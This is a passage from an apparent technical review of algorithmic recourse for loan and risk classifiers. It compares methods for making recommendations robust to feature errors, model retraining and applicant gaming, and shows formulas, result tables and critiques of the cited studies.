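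The paper describes λ in two ways. In the main text, λ multiplies the loss and grows each round, because it is multiplied by a factor γ greater than 1. In the appendix, λ starts at 1 and shrinks, because γ is 0.9. The appendix probably treats λ as a weight on cost, since it warns that a large λ gives too little weight to crossing the decision boundary. Shrinking the weight on cost has the same effect as increasing the weight on the loss. But anyone who used 0.9 in the algorithm as printed would make the search give less and less weight to acceptance.

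### How well the advice held up

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested both methods on the five datasets they had used to show that ordinary recommendations are fragile. They computed recommendations meant to withstand errors of up to ε, with ε set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. They then reran the Carlini–Wagner attack and counted a recommendation as fragile if the smallest harmful error the attack found was no larger than ε.

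For the linear classifiers, every recommendation held at all four error levels. The smallest harmful errors were only slightly larger than ε, so the recommended changes were hardly larger than necessary. For the neural networks, the method was effective at 0.001 and 0.01, but some recommendations failed at 0.1 and 0.5. In the census data, an error of 0.1 is about 1.2 hours of work a week, and an error of 0.5 is about 6 hours. In the German credit data, they correspond to about 280 and 1,400 Deutsche Marks of loan. For neural networks, the method therefore becomes unreliable at about the size of error that a bank might worry about, though its recommendations were still much less brittle than ordinary ones.

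The linear result matches Proposition 4, whose proof is stronger evidence than the test. For neural networks the test is the only evidence, and it probably overstates the method's reliability somewhat, because the attack is also a step-by-step search that can miss the worst error. The errors in the test also came from the same causal model that the team used to compute the advice, so the test shows how well the algorithm solves the problem it was given, but not whether real applicants' circumstances change as the model assumes.

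### Features to change and features to keep

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, also treat the person's features as uncertain. They observe that most advice changes only a few features and relies on the rest staying the same, and that it fails in different ways depending on which of these two groups is perturbed.

If a feature the person is changing falls short, such as savings earning less than expected, the person can make up the difference by continuing in the same direction. Planning for the largest plausible setback is therefore enough, and it adds very little computation. A feature that was supposed to stay the same is harder to protect, because the person may be unable to reverse a change in it, as when inflation rises and the bank stops making certain loans. A small change may also do more harm than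 a large one, so checking only the largest changes is not enough. Virgolin and Fracaros instead try 64 random changes to these features and prefer advice that still works after most of them. This method works for any model, but it doesn't guarantee that the advice will hold in the worst case.

They tested the approach on five datasets, using random forests and neural networks. They chose the possible changes themselves, such as savings up to 10 per cent above or below plan, or a court delay that makes a defendant up to two years older. With random forests, an ordinary search rarely found fully robust advice by accident. Its answer was close to the robust search's answer in 54 per cent of cases on the housing data, but in only 27 per cent on the credit data and almost none on the income data.

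Robust advice took between one and seven times as much effort to follow as ordinary advice when no adverse change occurred. After an adverse change, people with ordinary advice generally needed 5 to 10 times the original effort to recover, and in some cases more than 100 times. Whether robust advice is worth the extra effort therefore depends on how often such changes occur, which cannot be estimated from the experiments because Virgolin and Fracaros chose the changes themselves. They also assume that features do not influence one another. If savings depend on income, a person who changes her income cannot keep her savings as they are, and the division between features to change and features to keep becomes less clear.

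Uncertainty about features can also serve fairness. If the uncertainty set contains the same applicant with a different gender, as in the approach of Ehyaei and colleagues, robust advice has to work for both versions of the person. But this can demand more than necessary from some applicants. If a biased classifier required a total of 4.5 from women and 4 from men, the robust advice would be for everyone to reach 4.5, so men would have to do more than the classifier requires of them, and the classifier would still be biased. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) considers changing the classifier instead. It proposes fairness criteria for groups and individuals that count the downstream effects of each action, and discusses whether changes in society would sometimes be a better remedy than constraints on the classifier.

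### Choosing a failure rate

The file may be correct and the applicant may still miss the target slightly, for example because her raise is a little smaller than planned. Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose formula for random errors shows that the cheapest advice fails half the time, built a method called PROBE that lets the applicant choose an acceptable failure rate r. For a linear score, the advice should aim above the threshold by

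s = σ‖w‖ Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each feature and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, an applicant in the running example who accepts a 35 per cent chance of failure should aim for a total of 4.05, and one who accepts 5 per cent should aim for 4.23. No margin brings the rate to zero, because a normal distribution allows errors of any size. For other models, PROBE searches step by step for advice that is cheap, wins acceptance and has an estimated failure rate below r.

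The team compared PROBE with Wachter's search, the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, and ROAR. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) introduced ROAR, which guards against changes in the model. The table gives the average cost of the advice for logistic regressions, with the failure rate under random errors in brackets. PROBE's target was a failure rate of at most 35 per cent.

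| Method | Adult (census) | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 0.62 (46%) | 0.22 (47%) | 0.49 (45%) |
| PROBE | 1.56 (34%) | 0.63 (28%) | 0.60 (24%) |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | 2.68 (2%) | 1.74 (0%) | 1.27 (35%) |
| ROAR | 3.56 (0%) | 2.99 (0%) | 1.74 (0%) |

PROBE's recommendations require smaller changes than those of the worst-case methods, mainly because it allows between a quarter and a third of attempts to fail. It beat the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on both size of change and reliability only on the Give Me Some Credit data.

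The table is also a poor guide to how much Proposition 4 requires people to change. The team set that method to withstand errors of 0.01, then tested it with random errors whose standard deviation was 0.1 in every feature. By the team's own formula, a margin of 0.01 would leave a failure rate of about 46 per cent. The 2 per cent failure rate on the census data suggests that the version they tested went about 0.2 past the boundary, 20 times further than Proposition 4 requires, so much of the change it recommended was unnecessary. On neural networks, this version found working advice for only 2 to 6 per cent of people. Algorithm 1 does not use a local linear approximation of the network, which Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest was the cause of this low rate.

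### When the model may change

Banks retrain their models, and advice that worked under the old model may fail under the new one. ROAR looks for the features x″ that minimise

(largest loss for x″ under any weights w + δ) + λ · cost(x, x″)

where δ is a change in the model's weights, up to some limit. It alternates between finding the most damaging δ and moving x″ to counter it. For a neural network, it first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near the applicant. The procedure closely resembles Algorithm 1, but it protects against a different event. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, describe the fragility result of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues as one about changes to the model, when in fact it concerns the applicant's features.

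Suppose retraining could lower each weight in the running example by up to 0.1 while the threshold stays at 4. In the worst case both weights are 0.9, so the applicant needs a total of 4.444 and a raise of 1.222. Unlike the margin in Proposition 4, which is constant, the margin here grows with her income and savings, because lowering a weight subtracts more from a larger figure.

Upadhyay and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much more a person may have to change to follow ROAR's advice than to follow ordinary advice. The limit is too loose to be of much use, because at 95 per cent confidence one of its terms alone is 1.2 times the greatest distance between any two people in the data.

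Kayastha and colleagues show that part of the extra effort that robust recommendations require comes from the search method rather than from robustness itself. Even for linear models, ROAR's optimization problem can have several local minima, and ROAR can stop at one that isn't the best. Their algorithm always finds the best recommendation for linear models and for simple extensions such as logistic regression. It can do this because the worst-case change shifts every weight against the applicant by the maximum amount, and the direction of each shift depends only on the sign of the matching feature. The algorithm improves one feature at a time and updates the worst-case model when a feature reaches zero. It also ran 10 to 100 times faster than ROAR.

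Kayastha and colleagues mainly propose using a forecast of the next model, which a bank might have if it is about to tighten its policy. If the bank expects only the weight on savings to fall to 0.9, a raise of 1.105 is enough. But if both weights fall to 0.9, an applicant who followed that advice would score 3.79, and the classifier would reject her. The bank can therefore set how far it trusts the forecast. In their experiments, giving up a little worst-case protection often made the recommended change much smaller if the forecast was right.

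*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) reduces the change an applicant must make by considering a smaller set of possible models. It limits the total change across all weights instead of letting every weight change by the full amount. For a linear model, the worst case then puts the whole change on the weight of the applicant's largest feature. The algorithm solves one simple problem for each feature and direction and keeps the best answer. In the running example, a limit of 0.1 on the total weight change means the applicant needs a raise of 1.105 instead of 1.222.

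The paper's theorem also covers other limits on the change, but the proof sketch works only for a limit on the total. If the limit of 0.1 applied to the Euclidean length of the change, the worst case would lower both weights by 0.071, and an applicant who got a raise of 1.105 would score 3.91 and fail.

The next table gives results for logistic regressions on 1,000 German loan applicants and 1,159 small-business loans. The figures are what Kyaw and colleagues call the price, which is the loss under the worst model plus 0.1 times the cost of the change. The limit on the change was 0.5.

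| Method | Limit applies to | German Credit | Small-business loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyaw and colleagues | Total change | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| ROAR | Total change | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Kayastha and colleagues | Each weight | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| ROAR | Each weight | 1.54 | 2.10 |

Methods with the same limit solve the same problem, so differences in price between them reflect how well they search. ROAR's price was 21 per cent higher than necessary on the German data and almost four times as high as necessary on the business loans. The two exact methods differ in price because limiting the total change in the weights gives the applicant less protection than limiting the change in each weight. This also explains the paper's most striking result, that the price for neural networks was at least 18 times lower with a limit on the total.

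An exact method also helps only if the next model falls within the limit. When Kyaw and colleagues tested their advice for small businesses on a model trained on data from a different period, their method gave the best trade-off between reliability and effort only where the advice was very likely to work. For advice that was less reliable but easier to follow, ROAR with a limit on each weight did better. They suggest that the retrained model was much further from the original than their limit allowed. With neural networks, no method always worked against the worst-case model, so here too the guarantee holds only for linear models. None of these methods accounts for how the advice may change the next model by changing the people whose data the bank uses to train it.

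### Robust advice and faked changes

None of the methods in this section stops an applicant from faking the recommended change. Avasarala and colleagues point out that most recourse methods do not check whether a change improves a person's real qualifications. In the running example, suppose the feasible actions include padding savings with borrowed money, at a cost of 0.1 per unit. The lowest-cost robust action is then to borrow 2.224, at a cost of 0.22, instead of getting a raise of 1.112, at a cost of 1.11. Everyone in the uncertainty set who follows this advice would be approved, but none of them would be able to repay the loan.

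Even if the bank removes padding from the list, an applicant who fakes the change does not have to meet the margin. The classifier still accepts a total of 4, so if she knows her own figures exactly, she needs to borrow only 2.

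## How training the classifier changes recourse and manipulation

A safety margin protects an honest applicant against small errors in her file, but it requires extra effort from her and leaves the bank's classifier unchanged. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that the bank share this burden by training a classifier for which robust advice exists more often and takes less extra effort, while accepting some loss of accuracy.

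### How features that nobody can change add to the cost

Their starting point is Proposition 6, which limits the extra cost of robust advice for a linear classifier. Write w_A for the weights on actionable features, w_U for the weights on the rest, and θ for the change that ordinary advice recommends. If features do not influence one another and the actionable ones have no upper or lower limit, some robust action satisfies

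extra cost / ordinary cost ≤ ε (‖w_A‖* + ‖w_U‖*) / (w_A·θ)

The denominator is the number of points the ordinary advice gains. Weights on unactionable features appear only in the numerator, so they can only raise the limit. An error in one of those features may lower the applicant's score, and she has to make up the loss through the features she can change.

Suppose the bank in the running example also scores the length of an applicant's credit history, with a weight of 2, and that, for now, savings do not follow income. If ε is 0.1 and the ordinary advice gains 2 points, the limit on the extra cost is 17 per cent. The limit falls to 10 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and to 7 per cent with no weight. Adding the two norms separately makes the limit looser than necessary. At a weight of 2, the margin in Proposition 4 raises the cost by only 12 per cent.

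The proof needs a slightly stronger condition on costs than the paper states. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues require only that two changes together cost no more than the same changes made separately. A cost that rounds each change up to a whole number of steps meets this condition, but it doubles when a change grows from 1 step to 1.1. The limit holds for costs that grow in proportion to the change, including the one in their experiments.

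Proposition 6 compares robust and ordinary advice for the same classifier, so it does not guarantee that everyone will need to make smaller changes after the classifier is retrained. An applicant with a low income and a long credit history may lose her loan when the bank gives credit history less weight. Unactionable features can also affect the score indirectly. If age raises income, a difference in age still changes the score through income even when the classifier ignores age.

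### The Actionable Locally Linear Regularizer

A regularizer is a penalty that training adds to the usual measure of prediction error. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call theirs the Actionable Locally Linear Regularizer, or ALLR. For a person with features x it is

R(x) = μ₁ max |h(x + δ) − h(x) − δ·∇h(x)| + μ₂ ‖∇h(x) for unactionable features‖

where the maximum covers all changes δ of size ε or less. Here h is the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and ∇h(x) lists how fast the score responds to each feature. The constants μ₁ and μ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

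The μ₁ penalty keeps the score close to a straight line around each person. Suppose the score were the square of income. Someone with an income of 0.5 would score 0.25, and a straight line with the slope at that point would give 0.35 at an income of 0.6. The actual score there would be 0.36, so the penalty would be 0.01 before multiplying by μ₁. Narrow stripes of acceptance and rejection, which can leave everyone without robust recourse, would incur a much larger penalty. The μ₂ penalty makes the score respond less to features such as age, a change that Proposition 6 supports. For a linear score the μ₁ penalty is always zero, so only the μ₂ penalty matters.

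Ustun and colleagues showed that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only actionable features and does not give everyone the same answer. But most features in real data are unactionable, and a bank that discarded them would often predict badly. ALLR is a compromise that keeps these features but makes the classifier rely on them less.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared ALLR with ordinary training, with training on actionable features alone, and with an earlier method by Ross and colleagues. They trained five classifiers for each method and dataset, then looked for advice that would withstand errors of 0.1 standard deviations. They counted advice as robust only if the Carlini–Wagner attack found no harmful error smaller than that. Compared with ordinary training, ALLR raised the percentage of rejected people with robust recourse by up to 100 per cent. Accuracy fell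 by at most 3 per cent, and on three of the five datasets it did not fall. Training on actionable features alone also made robust recourse much more common, but it often reduced accuracy substantially.

The changes advised under ALLR were generally no larger than those advised under ordinary training. However, this comparison covers only people who had recourse under both classifiers. Those who gained recourse through ALLR may well need to make larger changes.

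The team also trained neural networks with each penalty alone, and found that robust recourse became widely available only when they used both. Some of this gain may come from the search, because Algorithm 1 finds the worst-off person more easily when the score is nearly linear. Some people who appeared to gain robust recourse may therefore already have had it without the search detecting it.

### Training so that recourse exists

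Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2021), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, turned adversarial training around. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each person's features that most increases the model's error, and teaches the model to keep the correct answer anyway. With g for the score, y for the true label and Δ for the permitted changes, the two methods add these terms to the training objective:

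- Adversarial training: the largest loss(g(x + δ), y) for any δ in Δ
- Ross and colleagues: the smallest loss(g(x + δ), accept) for any δ in Δ

Ross and colleagues' method rewards the model when at least one permitted change leads to acceptance. In their experiments, Δ allowed one or two actionable features to change by up to 0.75 standard deviations. The table gives their results for recourse found by a step-by-step search like Wachter's.

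| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Ross and colleagues | Rejected people with recourse, ordinary training | Rejected people with recourse, Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 83% | 79% | 21% | 50% |
| COMPAS | 67% | 57% | 58% | 100% |
| Bail | 64% | 63% | 32% | 100% |
| German Credit | 60% | 53% | 80% | 86% |

The loss of accuracy was substantial, at 10 percentage points on COMPAS and 7 on the German data, although Ross and colleagues describe it as not noticeable. The COMPAS figures imply that the new model gave about 98 per cent of defendants the favourable label outright, up from about 72 per cent. It was barely more accurate than a rule that gives everyone that label. The perfect recourse rate is therefore based on only around ten rejected people in each test set of 500.

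They also show that a bank can set the acceptance threshold on held-out data to ensure, with high confidence, that at least 95 per cent of people are either accepted or have recourse. Accepted people count towards the 95 per cent, so a lenient bank can meet the target without giving recourse to anyone it rejects. On the census data, meeting the target lowered the F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives, from 0.64 to 0.53 for their model and from 0.70 to 0.40 for the ordinary one.

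Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this method makes the classifier very sensitive to actionable features, which is a problem when those features may contain errors. Ross and colleagues did test their recommendations against random noise and found that most survived. The proportion that survived fell from 100 to 87 per cent on the census data and stayed at 100 per cent on COMPAS and Bail. But random noise rarely produces the worst-case error. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested worst-case errors, Ross and colleagues' method gave recourse that required only small changes, while ALLR was generally better at making robust recourse available.

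### Why adversarial training makes recourse harder

The results for ALLR seem to conflict with those of Krishna and colleagues, who found that making a classifier robust damages recourse. They applied standard adversarial training to logistic regressions and neural networks on credit, census and criminal-justice data. They varied the training radius ε, the largest change that the model is trained to resist, from 0 to 0.3. As ε grew, people had to make larger changes to obtain recourse on all three datasets. Validity, the share of recommendations that led to acceptance, fell to zero on average once ε passed 0.2. Deeper and wider networks showed the same pattern. The paper's theorems limit how much robust training can alter the size of the changes people must make, but they don't establish whether it increases or decreases them, so the evidence for an increase comes from these experiments.

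Both findings can hold because the two methods penalise different things. If each feature can change by up to ε, the worst change lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore discourages large weights on all features, including those an applicant could change to gain acceptance. ALLR discourages large weights only on unactionable features. For example, adversarial training penalises a linear score with a large weight on income, but ALLR does not.

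The studies also measure success differently. Krishna and colleagues look at ordinary advice, and measure how much a person must change by the Euclidean distance between their old and new features. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues look for advice that still works after an error of 0.1 standard deviations, and add up the sizes of the changes instead. In the first study, ε is a change that should not alter the classifier's decision, while in the second it is an error that should not stop the advice from working.

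Krishna and colleagues measured the fall in validity to zero "under resource constraints", meaning that the search could stop before finding recourse. Ustun and colleagues proved that everyone has recourse under a linear classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, if no feature has a limit and at least one is actionable. For such a model, zero validity means either that the search failed or that the model no longer accepted anyone.

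In the running example, a search can fail even if the rule stays the same. Suppose the bank divides both weights and the threshold by 10. It still accepts exactly the people with a total of at least 4. But Wachter's search with a fixed λ of 0.1, which previously took the applicant to a total of 3.9, now stops at 2.3 because the distance penalty outweighs the smaller gain in score. Increasing the emphasis on acceptance would fix this. Adversarial training tends to shrink weights in this way, so it may have made recourse harder to find as well as increasing the changes people must make.

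Neither team measured how often advice that withstands errors exists for adversarially trained classifiers. Adversarial training could make such advice more or less common. It moves acceptance further from rejected applicants, but it also widens the regions where small errors leave the decision unchanged, and robust advice has to lead applicants into such a region.

In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) attribute much of the problem to using one radius for everybody. If a model keeps its decision for every change up to ε, no rejected person can have recourse through a change smaller than ε. People just short of the threshold therefore lose the small changes that would otherwise have got them accepted. Adaptive training gives each person in the training data their own radius, which grows when an attack on that person fails and shrinks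 when it succeeds. A related method, max-margin training, pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified people up to a set distance.

They trained seven neural networks on each of three datasets: census records, records of 9,871 home-equity borrowers, and data on 150,000 people from a credit-scoring competition. Recourse took less effort with adaptive training than with fixed radii. With max-margin training, recourse took almost the same effort as with no adversarial training, and the model resisted attacks better.

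The result is unintuitive, as Hardy and colleagues say, because a rejected applicant's shortest route to acceptance is also the smallest successful attack, so a model cannot lengthen one without lengthening the other. One possible explanation is that they attacked everyone in the test data but calculated recourse only for rejected people. If the protection went mainly to accepted people, attacks would fail more often while recourse stayed easy. That would do little to protect a bank from gaming, since accepted applicants have no reason to game the model.

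### What these methods do to gaming

None of these experiments tested whether applicants could fake the recommended changes, so the consequences for gaming are inferred from how the methods work. Adversarial training raises the cost of both fake and honest changes. Suppose it moves the threshold in the running example from 4 to 4.4. The applicant now needs either a raise of 1.2 instead of 1, at a cost of 1.2, or borrowed savings of 2.4 instead of 2, at a cost of 0.24. Both options cost 20 per cent more than before, and borrowing still costs a fifth as much as getting the raise.

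Raising the threshold further would drive out honest applicants first. If a loan is worth 2 to an applicant, earning a raise is worthwhile only when she is at most 4 points short. Padding is worthwhile up to 20 points, provided that somebody will lend her the money. Adaptive radii do not solve this problem because they depend on whether a change flips the prediction, not whether it would improve repayment.

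ALLR could make gaming easier. Many unactionable features, such as age or an old default in a lender's own records, are hard to fake because the applicant has no control over them. ALLR shifts the classifier away from these features and towards ones that people can change. If the weight on savings doubles as a result, each borrowed pound adds twice as many points to an applicant's score. The method of Ross and colleagues carries the same risk, since its training directly favours models whose decisions are easy to change.

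Ross and colleagues recognise that someone might follow a recommendation, get the loan and still fail to repay, and they made two checks. On the German data, their training increased the share of people who had recourse consistent with an assumed causal model. They also trained classifiers to tell recommended feature values from real records, and these did little better than guessing, with accuracies between 47 and 56 per cent. But a dishonest applicant also wants values that look real, and the forged payslip and borrowed savings in the running example would pass any such test.

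A bank could apply ALLR's μ₂ penalty to the features that are easiest to fake, instead of those that nobody can change. This would protect the classifier but make recourse harder. Removing every changeable feature is the extreme version of this idea, and when Kireev and colleagues did so with their home-loan model, it lost most of its predictive power. A penalty would be less drastic than removal, and it could spare changeable features that the bank can easily verify, such as a salary paid into an account at the same bank.

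### Advice that nobody could follow

The recourse rates also depend on which features the researchers treated as actionable. In the COMPAS data, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used four features: age, race, sex and the number of prior convictions. They treated only the number of convictions as actionable, and allowed it only to fall. A defendant can honestly lower that number only by correcting an error or having a conviction expunged. ALLR makes the classifier rely less on age, race and sex, which may be desirable for other reasons, but the robust recourse it creates here still requires the defendant to reduce the number of prior convictions.

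The Bail data raise a similar problem. A person can complete more years of school, but cannot undo prison rule violations that are already on file. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adopted these two features to match the experiments of Ross and colleagues, so the comparison between the methods also assumes that a person can change both. A count of violations or convictions in the past few years would fall with good behaviour, so advice to lower it would be meaningful, though slow to follow.

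In the German data, the actionable features are the length and amount of the loan, which were chosen because they and age were the only continuous features. An applicant can ask for a smaller loan, and doing so probably makes repayment easier. But this only changes the loan request, and the advice never involves changing the borrower's other 18 features. In the census data, education and working hours can rise or fall within set limits, so the search may in principle recommend less education. The semi-synthetic loan data come closest to ordinary lending advice, since education, income and savings can only rise, but the applicants are simulated.

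The search problems in Krishna et al. and Hardy et al. place no limits on which features may change, so a recommendation could lower someone's age. The recourse costs they report are therefore a better measure of distance to the decision boundary than of people's effort.

These choices do not undermine the mathematics, and ALLR does make a classifier respond more to whichever features the bank chooses. But the main reported gain in robust recourse counts a change to any feature on the researchers' list as possible, and the only feature listed for COMPAS is one that defendants can hardly ever change.

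### Training that rewards only improvement

Another approach is to account for the difference between improving and gaming during training. In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and Liu (2020) divide features into three groups. Immutable features, such as age, cannot change. Changing an improvable feature, such as education, affects the true outcome, while changing a manipulable feature, such as social media presence, does not. They treat features whose effects are unknown as manipulable.

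They then imagine two responses from each person. In one, the person changes only manipulable features, reaching x_M. In the other, the person changes only improvable features, reaching x_I. Training minimises

P(h(x_M) ≠ y) + λ P(h(x_I) ≠ accept)

The first probability is high when manipulation leads to wrong decisions, and the second is high when honest effort does not lead to acceptance. The constant λ sets the balance between them, and a very large λ produces a classifier that accepts everyone. In the running example, the rule that requires an income of at least 2 keeps both probabilities low.

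Applicants can combine genuine improvement with manipulation, and Chen and colleagues show how hard this is to prevent. Their cost function is the square root of a sum of squared changes, each scaled by its difficulty, so people spread their effort over several features. If the classifier gives any weight to a manipulable feature, almost everyone who responds will change it at least a little. Anyone who could win acceptance by honest effort alone could also win it with some manipulation mixed in, and so could some people for whom honest effort alone would not be enough.

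With that cost function, if padding costs a tenth as much per unit as a raise, the applicant in the running example would raise her income by about 0.04 and pad her savings by about 1.92. Even if the weight on savings were cut to a tenth of the weight on income, she would still pad her savings by about nine times as much as she raised her income.

In *Learning to Incentivize Improvements from Strategic Agents* (2023), Chen and colleagues report that their classifiers matched the accuracy of existing methods on simulated and real data, with more improvement and less manipulation, even when they put some features in the wrong group. They leave open how a bank should sort the features, which is the causal problem that Miller and colleagues showed to be unavoidable. Sorting by feature is also crude for lending, because "improvement" and "manipulation" describe actions, and an applicant can change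 the same feature either way. She can raise her savings by spending less or by borrowing from a relative, and she can raise her recorded income by earning more or by forging a payslip.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, try to do without labels. They estimate how likely people with given features are to have a good outcome, then assume that this relationship holds after people change their features. Under this assumption, an applicant who moves from x to x′ is as likely to repay as one who started at x′. With one feature, the best threshold then lies between the ordinary one and the stricter one that treats every change as gaming.

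The table shows their results on the home-equity data. Attias and colleagues (2025) also allow for improvement, but they fix in advance which changes a person can make.

| Training method | People who changed features | People who became qualified | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 141 | 35 | 38.9% |
| Treats all changes as gaming | 44 | 17 | 32.5% |
| Attias and colleagues | 66 | 25 | 25.7% |
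| Shrivastava and colleagues | 92 | 47 | 22.0% |

The experiment simulated improvements in creditworthiness by drawing each person's new outcome at random from the estimated probabilities, so the figures show what would happen if the assumption were true. That assumption is false in the running example. If everyone's savings start out equal to their income, a total of at least 4 predicts repayment perfectly, and no one could tell from the data that only income matters. A model that learned this rule would classify an applicant with an income of 1 and borrowed savings of 3 as improved. Shrivastava and colleagues list causal models that separate improvement from gaming as future work, and that work seems essential for a lender.

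They also prove that, within their model, the classifier designed to resist gaming never makes more errors than the ordinary one, even when people really improve. They recommend it when a bank cannot estimate outcomes after people respond. This advice is reasonable for accuracy, but the stricter threshold also makes creditworthy borrowers work for loans they already deserve.

Causal structure also affects how much effort people put into desirable features, which Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) study in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*. In the running example, a raise leads to more savings, which makes honest effort more attractive, but padding is still the better option because it takes a tenth as much effort.

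In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Günlük and colleagues (2026) prove that a classifier using only cause variables has the lowest possible error after any sufficiently large response, provided that the random influences on the outcome stay within certain bounds. Suppose people repay a bank loan if their income plus luck is at least 2, and luck ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Everyone with an income of 2.5 or more repays, and nobody with an income below 1.5 does. If the bank requires 2.5, and everyone who earns at least 1.5 finds it worthwhile to raise their income to 2.5, nobody remains in the range where repayment depends on luck, and the bank makes no mistakes.

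If people can get only small raises, some will stay between 1.5 and 2.5, and the bank may then do better by using other features that help predict repayment. The result also depends on the raises being real. An applicant who earns 1 and forges a payslip for 2.5 still gets the loan, because the classifier relies on the right cause but receives a false value for it.

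## What happens when the classifier is retrained on people who followed advice

Banks retrain their classifiers on recent records, and once a bank gives advice, those records include people who followed it. If the advice made them better borrowers, the new classifier will probably keep accepting people like them. If it only made them look better, many will default, and the new classifier may reject the next person who does exactly what the bank recommended. ROAR and similar methods guard against changes from retraining, but they don't account for changes caused by the advice itself.

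*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives an example from car insurance. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so an insurer's model learns to treat minivans as low-risk. A reckless driver who buys one on the insurer's advice gets a better rating but drives as before. Once enough reckless drivers do this, owning a minivan no longer indicates a careful driver, and a retrained model no longer treats minivans as low-risk.

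### Advice that has to improve the outcome

One remedy is to change what the advice must achieve. Write Y(a) for the applicant's true outcome after action a, and t for a probability that the bank chooses. Three methods all look for the lowest-cost change, but under different conditions:

- Counterfactual explanations: h(x′) = 1
- Causal recourse: P(h(CF(x, a)) = 1) ≥ t
- Improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR): P(Y(a) = 1) ≥ t

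Advice from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse has to improve the prediction, while advice from ICR has to improve the true outcome. In the running example, padding savings is much easier than earning a raise, so the first two methods' advice to the applicant with income 1 and savings 1 is to borrow 2. ICR's advice is to get a raise of 1, because no amount of borrowing will make her able to repay.

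König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, require that advice lead to improvement, but deliberately do not require that the current classifier accept the applicant. Their 2021 proposal required both. Suppose an applicant has an income of 1 and no savings. A raise of 1 would give her an income of 2 and savings of 1, so she could repay, but the classifier would reject her because her total is 3. To be accepted as well, she would need a raise of 1.5. König and colleagues think it wrong to withhold the easier route because of a flaw in the classifier. They propose that the bank assess returning applicants with a second predictor that also uses their earlier files and the actions they took.

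This predictor lets the bank turn a probability of improvement into a probability of acceptance. If its scores are accurate, they average at least t among people who follow the advice. An accepted person's score is at most 1 and a rejected person's is at most the decision threshold τ. If a share η of these people are accepted, then t ≤ η + (1 − η)τ, which gives

η ≥ (t − τ) / (1 − τ)

With a threshold of 0.5, advice that gives a 95 per cent chance of improvement therefore gives at least a 90 per cent chance of acceptance. If the chance of improvement is 75 per cent, the chance of acceptance is at least 50 per cent.

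The individual version of ICR needs the full structural causal model, but a weaker version needs only the causal graph, which shows which variables influence which. The weaker version averages over people who share the features that the action cannot affect. For example, it might predict how vaccination changes the risk of Covid for people in the same postcode, while the individual version would also use the person's symptoms. With the weaker version, the bank can keep its ordinary classifier if that classifier is as accurate as possible and no hidden factor influences several variables.

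König and colleagues tested the methods in four simulated settings, with 200 people in each of 10 runs. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from causes such as a degree and from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). ICR recommended a degree or work experience. In the three settings where gaming was possible and easy, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved almost nobody, while ICR reliably did improve people. In the fourth, every feature was a cause, and causal recourse improved about half the people, as expected of advice that aims for a 50 per cent threshold.

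The team also trained other models of similar accuracy on the same data. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, but they accepted people who had followed ICR almost as often as the original model did. Following ICR took more effort, since earning a degree takes longer than making a few commits. The team gave ICR the correct causal model in every setting, so the results are close to the best it could do.

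A bank that promises to honour its advice has a further reason to care whether the advice makes applicants more likely to repay. If it doesn't, the promise is what König and colleagues call "a binding commitment to misclassification".

### Why accuracy can fall when everyone is honest

Even if people who follow advice really improve, the bank may not benefit. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's error rate with and without recourse in two extreme cases. In the compliant case, people who move to new features become as likely to repay as others who already had those features. In the defiant case, their chance of repaying does not change. The team avoids calling the defiant case "gaming" because people may follow advice in good faith and still not improve.

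Rejecting an applicant with a 10 per cent chance of repaying is a mistake 10 per cent of the time. The advice that requires the least change moves her just to the decision boundary, where, for the most accurate possible classifier, the chance of repaying is 50 per cent. If she complies, accepting her is a mistake half the time. If she is defiant, her chance of repaying is still 10 per cent, so accepting her is a mistake 90 per cent of the time. For any rejected person whose chance of repaying is p, the error rises from p to ½ if they comply or to 1 − p if they are defiant, since p is below ½.

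Theorem 1 in the paper shows that recourse raises the error rate whenever anyone follows it, under three assumptions. The classifier makes as few errors as possible, the chance of a good outcome is one half everywhere on its boundary, and larger changes in the same direction take more effort. In an example with two equally large groups of people with bell-shaped distributions, the error rate rises from about 12 per cent to 31 per cent if everyone complies and to 50 per cent if everyone is defiant.

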